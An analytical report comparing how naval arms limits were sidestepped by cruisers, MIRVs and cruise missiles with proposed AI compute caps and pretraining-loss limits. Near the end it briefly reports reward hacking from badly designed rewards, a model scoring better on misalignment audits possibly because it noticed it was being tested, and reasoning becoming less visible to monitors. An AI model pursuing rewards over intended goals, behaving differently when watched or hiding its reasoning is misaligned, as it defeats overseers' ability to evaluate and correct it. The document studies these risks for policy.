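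Japan laid down the first of four such ships, *Mogami*, in October 1931. Each had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre allowed on a light cruiser. The Japanese navy declared their standard displacement as 8,500 tons. The true design figure was about 9,500, and it rose to around 11,000 after the navy strengthened the weak hulls and corrected the poor stability. Because Japan's light cruisers counted towards a total tonnage limit, the four ships used up 34,000 tons of the allowance while displacing about 44,000. Naval Gazing calls the class "probably the most egregious violators of the treaty tonnage limit".

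The designers had also left room for larger guns. In 1939 and 1940, when treaties no longer bound Japan, the navy replaced the fifteen 6.1-inch guns on each ship with ten 8-inch guns. That added four heavy cruisers to the twelve Japan had under the treaty.

Building large light cruisers was legal, as was changing their guns after the treaty had ended, but under-declaring their weight was cheating. A drafter would need a different remedy for each: a size limit for the light category, a rule against building in room for forbidden equipment, and inspection of weights.

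The other navies copied the legal part. The United States laid down nine cruisers of about 10,000 tons between 1934 and 1936, the Brooklyn class and two near-sisters, each with fifteen 6-inch guns. Britain had wanted small cruisers since Geneva and was building some of little more than 5,000 tons, but from 1934 it also laid down ten ships of 9,000 to 10,000 tons, each with twelve 6-inch guns. Each of these used almost as much tonnage as two of the small ships Britain needed for its trade routes.

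In the London treaty of 1936, the remaining parties limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, according to Naval Gazing (2019). Japan, whose ships had prompted the rule, did not sign.

### Did the treaty cause the cruiser race?

Some writers have no doubt that the Washington limits caused the competition in treaty cruisers. The 1931 article argued that the experience of the war gave European navies no reason to build these ships, and that the treaty's framers had unknowingly forced them to do so, raising spending "all along the line". The publisher's description of *Warships After London* (Pen and Sword) also traces the competition to the treaty. It adds that France and Japan took particular advantage of the freedom to build cruisers and submarines because they had accepted fewer battleships.

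There is also good evidence that the navies would have built many cruisers without a treaty. *Peace and Disarmament* records that Japan's 1920 programme already included twelve cruisers, the same number as the heavy cruisers it laid down over the next decade. American admirals had been asking for 10,000-ton ships since 1920, and their navy commissioned no cruisers between 1908 and 1923. Even the 1931 article reports that a race in light cruisers and battlecruisers was straining national budgets before the conference met.

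The British figures support the same conclusion. Under the London treaty's rules, a cruiser was due for replacement after 16 or 20 years, depending on when it was laid down. At 20 years, a fleet of 50 needs 2.5 new ships a year and a fleet of 70 needs 3.5. Britain laid down 15 in eight years, or fewer than two a year. Most of its older cruisers dated from the war and would not be due for replacement until the 1930s, so some of this building was early. But if the Admiralty had waited, dozens of ships would have worn out at about the same time.

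The treaty's effect on design is easier to see than its effect on numbers. Navies that had built cruisers of many sizes then built 42 out of 48 to the same limit. The limit probably made the smallest cruisers larger and kept the largest ones smaller. American engineers had sketched cruisers of up to 12,000 tons in 1920, and without a treaty the same fear of meeting a stronger opponent could have pushed designs well past 10,000 tons.

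The treaty probably saved more than the cruisers cost, even if it was responsible for all of them. It stopped work on 23 capital ships that the United States, Britain and Japan had under construction or on order, four of which became aircraft carriers. The two battleships that Britain built in the 1920s cost about £7.5 million, or $36 million, each. At that price, the 19 ships that were not converted would have cost about $690 million, compared with $480 million for the cruisers of all five powers. Builders had already spent part of the money on the unfinished ships, but the estimate leaves out crews and fuel, eight more capital ships that Japan planned, and any that the three navies would have started during the ten-year pause in building.

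The later history from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that most present-day historians accept that the naval treaties reduced defence spending, but that the treaties did not end the competitive spirit among naval officers. On this evidence, the claim that the treaty merely moved the arms race from battleships to cruisers is wrong. There is good support for the weaker claim that the treaty shaped the cruisers navies built and made them more important by removing larger ships from the competition.

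### What made substitution strong

Substitution went furthest where navies compared individual ships with a rival's. A limit on total tonnage did not prevent this. Under the 1930 treaty, each large light cruiser reduced the number of others a navy could build, yet the United States and Britain still answered *Mogami* with ships of about the same size, because neither wanted its cruisers to lose a duel. A limit on each item does even less to prevent substitution. The draft agreement's ceiling on training runs is a limit of this kind, so developers competing on the quality of their models would have a strong reason to train up to it.

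Navies needed money as well as permission to build. The United States had the same rights as Britain after 1922 and a larger economy, but Congress funded few cruisers until the Geneva conference failed. France and Japan had the strongest motive to build cruisers and submarines, because these ships were worth more to a navy that could not have more battleships.

To substitute for battleships, cruisers also had to be able to do some of the same work. They could scout, raid trade and protect convoys, but according to the 1931 article, they could not survive contact with a line of battleships. They did not replace the battle fleet that the treaty had limited, however many a navy built. A compute cap would lack this protection if many permitted runs, or better methods within one run, could produce the same abilities as a single run above the ceiling.

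## Warheads and cruise missiles after the launcher freeze of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the 1972 limits on launchers, but the number of nuclear warheads they could fire at each other rose steeply. The main cause was the MIRV, which lets one missile attack several targets. American engineers were testing it before talks on a freeze began.

### How one missile reaches several targets

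A long-range missile's main engines burn for only a few minutes, after which its payload coasts through space. On a MIRVed missile, the payload is a small powered platform, called a bus, that carries several re-entry vehicles, each with one warhead. The bus steers onto a path towards the first target and releases one vehicle, then changes path and releases the next. An older design, the multiple re-entry vehicle, scattered its warheads around a single target, so analysts often counted the whole cluster as one warhead.

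The new warheads had to be smaller. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists a yield of 170 kilotons for each warhead on the first Minuteman III missiles and more than a megaton for the single warhead on a Minuteman II. The Minuteman III's three warheads together had less than half the explosive power of the Minuteman II's one, but they could destroy three separate targets.

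The American Minuteman force shows what this did to a launcher count. It had 1,000 silos, and at first every missile in them carried one warhead. By July 1975 the Air Force had put three-warhead missiles in 550 of the silos:

| | Silos | Warheads with one per missile | Warheads in July 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,100 |

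The number of warheads more than doubled without any new silos. The increase was larger at sea, where each Poseidon missile could carry ten warheads, according to the Naval Submarine League. The United States eventually fitted 496 submarine tubes with MIRVed missiles, which together could carry nearly 5,000 warheads.

MIRVs also reduced the number of missiles needed for a surprise attack on silos. Suppose each side has 1,000 silos and an attacker aims two warheads at every enemy silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With three per missile it needs 667 and keeps 333 in reserve, and with ten it needs only 200. Accurate MIRVs in silos therefore gave both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis, although submarines at sea could still retaliate.

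### Launchers and warheads, 1972 to 1985

The American warhead figures below come from the Historical Statistics of the United States, and the Soviet ones from Norris and Cochran. The launcher figures for 1979 describe November 1978. The two governments exchanged them for SALT II, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces them. The launcher figures for 1985 are approximate.

| | 1972 | 1979 | 1985 |
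|---|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 1,650 |
| American missile warheads | 5,002 | 7,896 | 7,861 |
| All American strategic warheads, including bombers | 12,362 | 14,148 | 14,040 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,358 | 2,348 | about 2,350 |
| All Soviet strategic warheads, including bombers | 2,550 | 6,700 | 9,997 |

The Soviet arsenal almost quadrupled in 13 years while the number of launchers stayed level. The number of American missile warheads rose by 57 per cent over the same period, but much of the American growth came earlier. The total nearly doubled from 2,726 in 1969 to its level in 1972.

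These totals are estimates. The American missile figures are about 5 per cent above what the missiles could carry, probably to allow for spares. The bomber figures are less certain, and the Pentagon published much lower ones. It reported 9,200 American warheads and 5,000 Soviet ones for January 1979. The two series used here give 14,227 and 5,517 for the end of 1978. Norris and Cochran explain that the Pentagon left out many bomber weapons because the true number would have revealed too much about its war plans.

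### The failed ban of 1970

President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). The Soviet Union was developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, and a missile that split into several warheads could overwhelm them. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968.

Flight tests could be seen from outside the country but the warheads in a silo could not, so a ban on testing MIRVs would work without inspectors only if it began before either side had tested them enough to trust them. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRVed Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more flights over the following year.

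Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was about to lead the SALT delegation, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. He warned that if negotiators leave some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In 1969 the agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its heavy missiles by 1978, so 400 missiles would carry 3,200 warheads. President Nixon would not let Smith make the proposal to the Soviet Union.

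In April 1970 each government offered a ban that the other could not accept:

- The United States would have banned testing and deployment, but not production, and it demanded inspections on Soviet territory. With its own tests nearly finished, it could have gone on building MIRVs and storing them, while the Soviet Union could not have begun testing.
- The Soviet Union would have banned production and deployment, but not testing, and it refused inspections. It could have caught up in testing, and nobody could have verified the ban on production.

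Kieninger argues that a ban was within reach and that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, designed their offer to fail. Congress wanted a proposal, and the demand for inspections made a Soviet refusal certain. Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor bans on both MIRVs and missile defences without inspectors. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the delegation had asked to add a production ban to the offer and that Washington had refused. Senior Soviet officials later told this delegate that they believed Moscow would have accepted a test ban.

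Kissinger gave a different account in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a March 1983 essay in Time. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded American programme that could offset the rapid Soviet missile build-up, and that the administration doubted Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. He also wrote that the Soviets had ignored hints that they should raise a MIRV ban.

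The American records support Kieninger's account of Washington's motives, since Nixon privately called MIRVs the one issue on which to hold the line, but they are weaker evidence about Moscow's. The Soviet proposal left out testing, the part of a ban that was easiest to verify, and the officials' recollections reached the public second-hand. A ban might have failed anyway, but the White House never made an offer that would have shown whether one was possible.

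There was little time to ban MIRVs before they were deployed. The United States completed its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970, and the first Minuteman III missiles went on alert on 19 August, 21 months before SALT I was signed. The first submarine with Poseidon missiles sailed in March 1971. The freeze therefore did not create MIRVs, and by 1972 it could have stopped them only by requiring the United States to remove weapons already in service.

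### From American lead to Soviet build-up

In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. He expected the American lead in warheads to last for the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

The lead did last that long, but the technological advantage shrank quickly. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. It eventually had 308 SS-18s, its largest missile, each carrying up to ten warheads. The maximum total of 3,080 was close to the 3,200 that Smith's agency had predicted for heavy missiles.

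American negotiators now wanted the MIRV limit they had previously avoided. In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the MIRVs it already had. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". At Vladivostok in 1974 the two sides agreed to an equal ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles, well above what either had deployed.

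### Long-range cruise missiles

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft carrying a warhead. It flies on wings through the atmosphere, while a ballistic missile coasts through space. SALT I placed no limit on cruise missiles, according to a 1973 NATO paper. In June 1972, weeks after the signing, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money to develop a long-range cruise missile for submarines.

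Cruise missiles were harder to count than silos because they were small enough to fit on aircraft, ships and trucks, and a short-range model could look much like a long-range one. There was also a dispute over how to count missiles carried by bombers. If each missile counted as a launcher, one aircraft with twenty would use up twenty places under the ceiling. President Ford and Kissinger rejected that method, and the dispute helped delay SALT II until 1979.

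Under the treaty, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a bomber equipped with cruise missiles able to fly more than 600 kilometres counted as one towards the 1,320 ceiling. That ceiling now covered these bombers as well as MIRVed missiles. Existing types of bomber could carry no more than twenty of the cruise missiles each, and the average across the force could not exceed 28, which left room for larger aircraft later. Because MIRVed missiles could fill only 1,200 of the 1,320 places, a country could have 120 such bombers without giving up any MIRVed missiles. At twenty each, those bombers could carry 2,400 cruise missiles.

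A protocol to the treaty barred both countries from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, but only until 31 December 1981. It let them keep developing and testing single-warhead models. The ban barely constrained the United States because its missiles were not ready. The protocol never took legal effect because the treaty did not, and the United States began deploying ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe in 1983. By the end of 1989, it also had about 1,600 cruise missiles on its bombers, according to Norris and Cochran.

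### The MIRV limits in SALT II

Besides the ceilings of 1,320 and 1,200, SALT II limited each side to 820 land-based MIRVed missiles, which posed the greatest threat to the other side's silos.

These ceilings came late and left room for growth. In November 1978 the United States had 1,046 MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union had 704, so the Soviet Union could still add 496 before reaching the limit of 1,200.

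The treaty's more useful innovation was a cap on warheads per missile. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more re-entry vehicles than it had already carried in a flight test. The limit was ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19 and four for the SS-17. The Minuteman III had flown with seven, but the United States promised to keep to three. For submarine-launched missiles the general maximum was fourteen. The treaty also counted each simulated release in a flight test as a warhead, to prevent either side from rehearsing extra releases without having them counted.

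SALT II limited both missiles and warheads per missile, so anyone could calculate the largest force it allowed. If the Soviet Union had filled its quota with 308 SS-18s, 512 SS-19s and 380 seven-warhead submarine missiles, it would have had 8,812 warheads on MIRVed missiles alone. Its entire strategic arsenal held 5,517 at the end of 1978. SALT II thus allowed much further growth but set an upper bound on it, which SALT I had not done.

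The MIRV limit eventually affected the United States, which retired the missile submarine USS *Sam Rayburn* in 1985 to stay within the limit as new submarines entered service.

### Schelling's criticism and the reply

The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, attacked this way of negotiating in *Foreign Affairs* in winter 1985. He wanted both sides to have weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate but could not destroy the other side's forces in a first strike, and he cared much less about how many they had. As quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), he blamed "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers" and complained that nobody gave a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers.

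Schelling approved of the 1972 agreements, especially the treaty limiting missile defences, but thought the talks had gone wrong afterwards. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that the qualities he listed as neglected included accuracy, readiness, speed of delivery and the number of warheads for each target. Kissinger had made a similar point in *Time* two years before Schelling, writing that SALT limited delivery vehicles just as warheads were becoming more numerous and more accurate.

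One reply to Schelling is that the United States chose this outcome. As Cameron explains, Congress was reluctant to pay for new strategic weapons after Vietnam, so the administration used the freeze to stop the Soviet build-up in launchers and move the competition into technology, where it expected to win. American leaders also believed that a technological lead reassured their allies. This explains the policy but does not address Schelling's concern, which was whether the resulting weapons made war more likely.

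A better defence of the freeze is that it made future arsenals easier to predict and later limits easier to write. The official history reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation describes the Interim Agreement as "essentially a holding action" to allow time for further talks. With the number of launchers fixed, each government could concentrate on estimating how many warheads each missile carried, using evidence from flight tests. SALT II turned those estimates into agreed maximums for each missile type, and START later used a similar method to limit warheads themselves.

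Schelling's alternative was also hard to put into a treaty in the 1970s. Satellites could count silos but could not measure a missile's accuracy or readiness. But negotiators could limit one quality, the number of warheads per missile, through flight tests, and they did so nine years after the 1970 proposals failed. Schelling's criticism is sound on that point. The holding action also lasted far longer than its negotiators intended, since no treaty limiting warheads was in force until 1994.

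### MIRVs and treaty cruisers compared

The 10,000-ton cruiser and the MIRVed missile both became more important after a treaty limited something else, but for different reasons. Designers treated the Washington treaty's limit on each ship as a target. SALT I set no such target for warheads per missile. It left MIRVs, which were already developed, uncounted, and both countries would probably have deployed them without an agreement. The freeze may have added some pressure, because the Nixon administration promised new missiles, submarines and bombers partly to win support for it from the Pentagon and conservatives.

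MIRVs also weakened the limit more than cruisers did. A cruiser could not replace a battleship in the line of battle, but one warhead from a MIRVed missile could destroy most targets that would otherwise have required a whole missile. The Washington powers could have restrained cruisers after 1922 by limiting their total tonnage, as three of them did in 1930, whereas a ban on MIRVs had to come before testing was complete.

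Better training methods for AI resemble MIRVs more than cruisers. Developers already have such methods, which increase what a training run of a given size can produce, as MIRVs increased what a silo could deliver. But MIRVs needed a long series of flight tests that foreign radars could observe, while developers test training methods inside data centres, where satellites cannot observe them.

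## How much AI progress could move around a compute cap

Under a compute cap, the easiest substitute for a larger training run is a better training method. Algorithmic efficiency, the factor in effective compute that accounts for better methods, measures the improvement. If it rises sixfold, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP can train a model as capable as one that needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP with the older method.

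### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard figure for older models. They collected more than 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023, all measuring how well a model predicts text, and fitted a formula relating those results to model size, data and date. The computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew 2.8 times a year. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to growth of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

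Developers now want models to do more than predict text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues measured progress using scores on practical tests. No single test suits both weak and strong models, so they gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that the score depends on the gap between them. This puts models that never took the same test on one scale. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The research group Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

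Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement, published a much higher figure in late 2025 for matching an existing capability. Scher estimated that the computation required falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, based on how little later developers needed to match a score that a larger model had reached first.

There are good objections to that range. Small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones (distillation), and the figure leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. Developers also train towards well-known tests, which raises scores more than general ability. And matching an existing model quickly does not show how quickly anyone can reach a capability that no model has yet. Distillation is less of an objection when judging a cap, because the large models of 2026 would still exist after governments agreed to a cap, and developers could keep training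 small models on the outputs of any that remained available.

### What a fixed ceiling would allow

If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what would have taken 10^24 × g^t FLOP in the first year. At a sixfold annual rise, that is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. The lowest rate in the table, 2.4, is about the square root of six, so two years of progress at that rate equal one year at the sixfold rate.

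| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Years until a permitted run equals 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |

At Scher's rates for catching up, a permitted run would match an existing model of 10^26 FLOP after only 14 to 20 months.

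A ceiling would still slow progress. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so with sixfold annual gains in efficiency, the effective size of the largest runs grows 24-fold a year. Under a fixed ceiling it would grow only sixfold, which is 44 per cent less growth on a logarithmic scale, assuming the cap doesn't affect efficiency itself.

### Innovation when large runs are illegal

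Whether efficiency would keep rising depends on how much computation researchers need to improve it. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation and hardware used to develop each. About half could have been developed under a very strict cap, whether it limited total computation to the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or limited hardware to the speed of eight H100s.

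Both caps are stricter than the draft agreement. GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the draft's ceiling, and the draft would allow an unmonitored cluster to have sixteen H100s. Counting innovations treats them as equally valuable, though some save far more computation than others. If the half of the innovations that fit under the caps supplied half of the progress, the yearly gain would fall from 6 times to the 2.4 times in the table. Barnett also found that, among innovations needing substantial resources, requirements had doubled each year, so the share that fits under a fixed cap would probably shrink.

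*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Jack Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-independent innovations, which help models of any size, from compute-dependent ones, which mainly help large models. In tests on small language models, the compute-independent innovations together cut the computation needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent innovations made the smallest models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones tested.

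*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the second kind has mattered more so far. The paper accounts for about 6,900-fold of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of that came from the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

A ceiling would limit such gains to their size at the largest permitted run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the benefit rises smoothly between those sizes, the factor is about 1.8 at 10^22 and 3.1 at 10^24. On those numbers, a ceiling of 10^24 would keep most of the benefit. It would, however, prevent the discovery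 of methods that only begin to help in larger runs.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, gives the most pessimistic forecast for algorithms without growing compute. The forecast is of AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In the paper's model, spending on compute also pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that slower growth in compute would slow growth in the time horizon in proportion. Under one projection of OpenAI's spending, AI systems that complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time arrive seven years later than if the trend had continued.

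The fact that two quantities rose together for six years is weak evidence about which caused the other. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up AI research enough to make progress self-sustaining, which is now harder to defend. AP (2026) reported that in November 2026 an independent monitoring group found that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats a doubling from extra AI labour, with no compute shortage yet holding it back, as evidence against the view that compute is a strict bottleneck. Davidson still thinks that a bottleneck could appear later, and that algorithms might improve much more slowly if training runs could not grow.

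The cause of the doubling is disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability trend steepened by a similar factor in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, possibly because it adopted the same technique later. If so, we can infer little about AI labour from the doubling.

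None of this work measures innovation under an actual cap, and a cap's effect would also depend on what it restricts. Whitfill and colleagues link algorithms to compute spending in general. Under a cap on each run, a company could still spend the same money on thousands of smaller experiments, unless the treaty also restricted research.

### A limit on pretraining loss

A limit could instead apply to the result of pretraining, so that better methods would count against it just as more computation would. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a version of this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so a measure of how well the model predicts summarises its general ability better than a collection of tests.

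Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. The model processes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

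Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Pachocki expects new and possibly transformative abilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but does not know what they will be.

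That point may be close. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, that would take 17 to 28 months.

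The recent rate may not last. The commenter gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the break. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity all at once. There are also doubts about the measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI admits that its text sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact.

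If gw is right, the episode is a small example of what could happen after a cap ends. Research continued while large runs stalled, and the loss fell abruptly when the runs resumed.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

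The most serious limitation is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
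|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to slow progress over those years, because nearly all of it came after pretraining.

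Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the pretraining loss look worse without harming the product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. Customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss, so a worse figure would not hurt sales. To get a low score on a capability test, however, a developer would have to sell a weaker model or lie.

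*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but a developer might have an innocent reason for using a new training objective or an odd way of splitting text.

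The third objection is about substitution. If pretraining had to stop at a fixed loss, Kaplan expects developers to apply very intensive reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper models, and perhaps to move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not apply. The limit would then shape what developers built, as the 10,000-ton limit shaped cruisers.

Kaplan considers this route more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue the reward instead of the intended goal. Anthropic gave four models the same post-training and audited them for misaligned behaviour, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. The score fell with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

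Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Pachocki favors a limit partly because, as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of what the model is doing. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too.

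Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after training, including general capability, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. The added measures would cover gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but relying on them sacrifices the main attraction of Pachocki's limit, a single number available before the later stages of training begin.

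### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure the substitution in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. The paper fits a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts each model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. The date captures everything that improved apart from pretraining.

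At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. Progress outside pretraining was therefore 52 per cent of the full rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov is unsure that it carries over. The leading companies' models are closed. A real limit would give these companies a reason to move people and computing capacity out of pretraining, which could raise the share. But the gains from reinforcement learning on an unchanged base could run out. The data don't show which effect is larger, because no developer in the sample was working under a limit.

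Larsen and colleagues think even a simple version of the proposal, a promise to go some months without training models with lower loss, would be worthwhile, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system better than the best human researchers. Such a system could then probably build more capable successors despite the limit.

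Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is that unused methods would build up behind a limit. A rival could steal them, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit lapsed. They answer that the delay may still do more good than the later acceleration does harm, particularly if governments or companies lift the limit gradually. They would favour the rule much more if it also restricted pretraining research. Unused methods would also build up behind a fixed FLOP ceiling, except for those developers could already use in runs below it.

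### Comparing loss between laboratories

A common limit also needs a common measurement, because companies split text into tokens differently. GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens to choose from and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If one company's system splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other's into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit based on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

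Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and Ivanov made a correction of that sort. The companies also test on different text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble one set of text for everyone. The choice of text might matter less than critics feared, since Ivanov got nearly the same result with computer code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection.

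This problem is easier than the cruiser yardstick of 1929 because the remaining disputes are mostly about units. But agreeing on units would not help with reinforcement learning or deliberate distortion.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic also disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. Kaplan added that a developer whose research continued without restriction might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

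In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes reinforcement learning and saw the figure as very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the figure is consistent with the largest models, such as Fable, having used more.

The disclosure most weakens the case for high thresholds. Two of the 2025 treaty plans would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP, at least ten times what most of these models needed. California's and New York's frontier AI laws set the threshold at 10^26. In a statement covered by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has since June 2026 recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors,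 so the change might affect it more than most of them.

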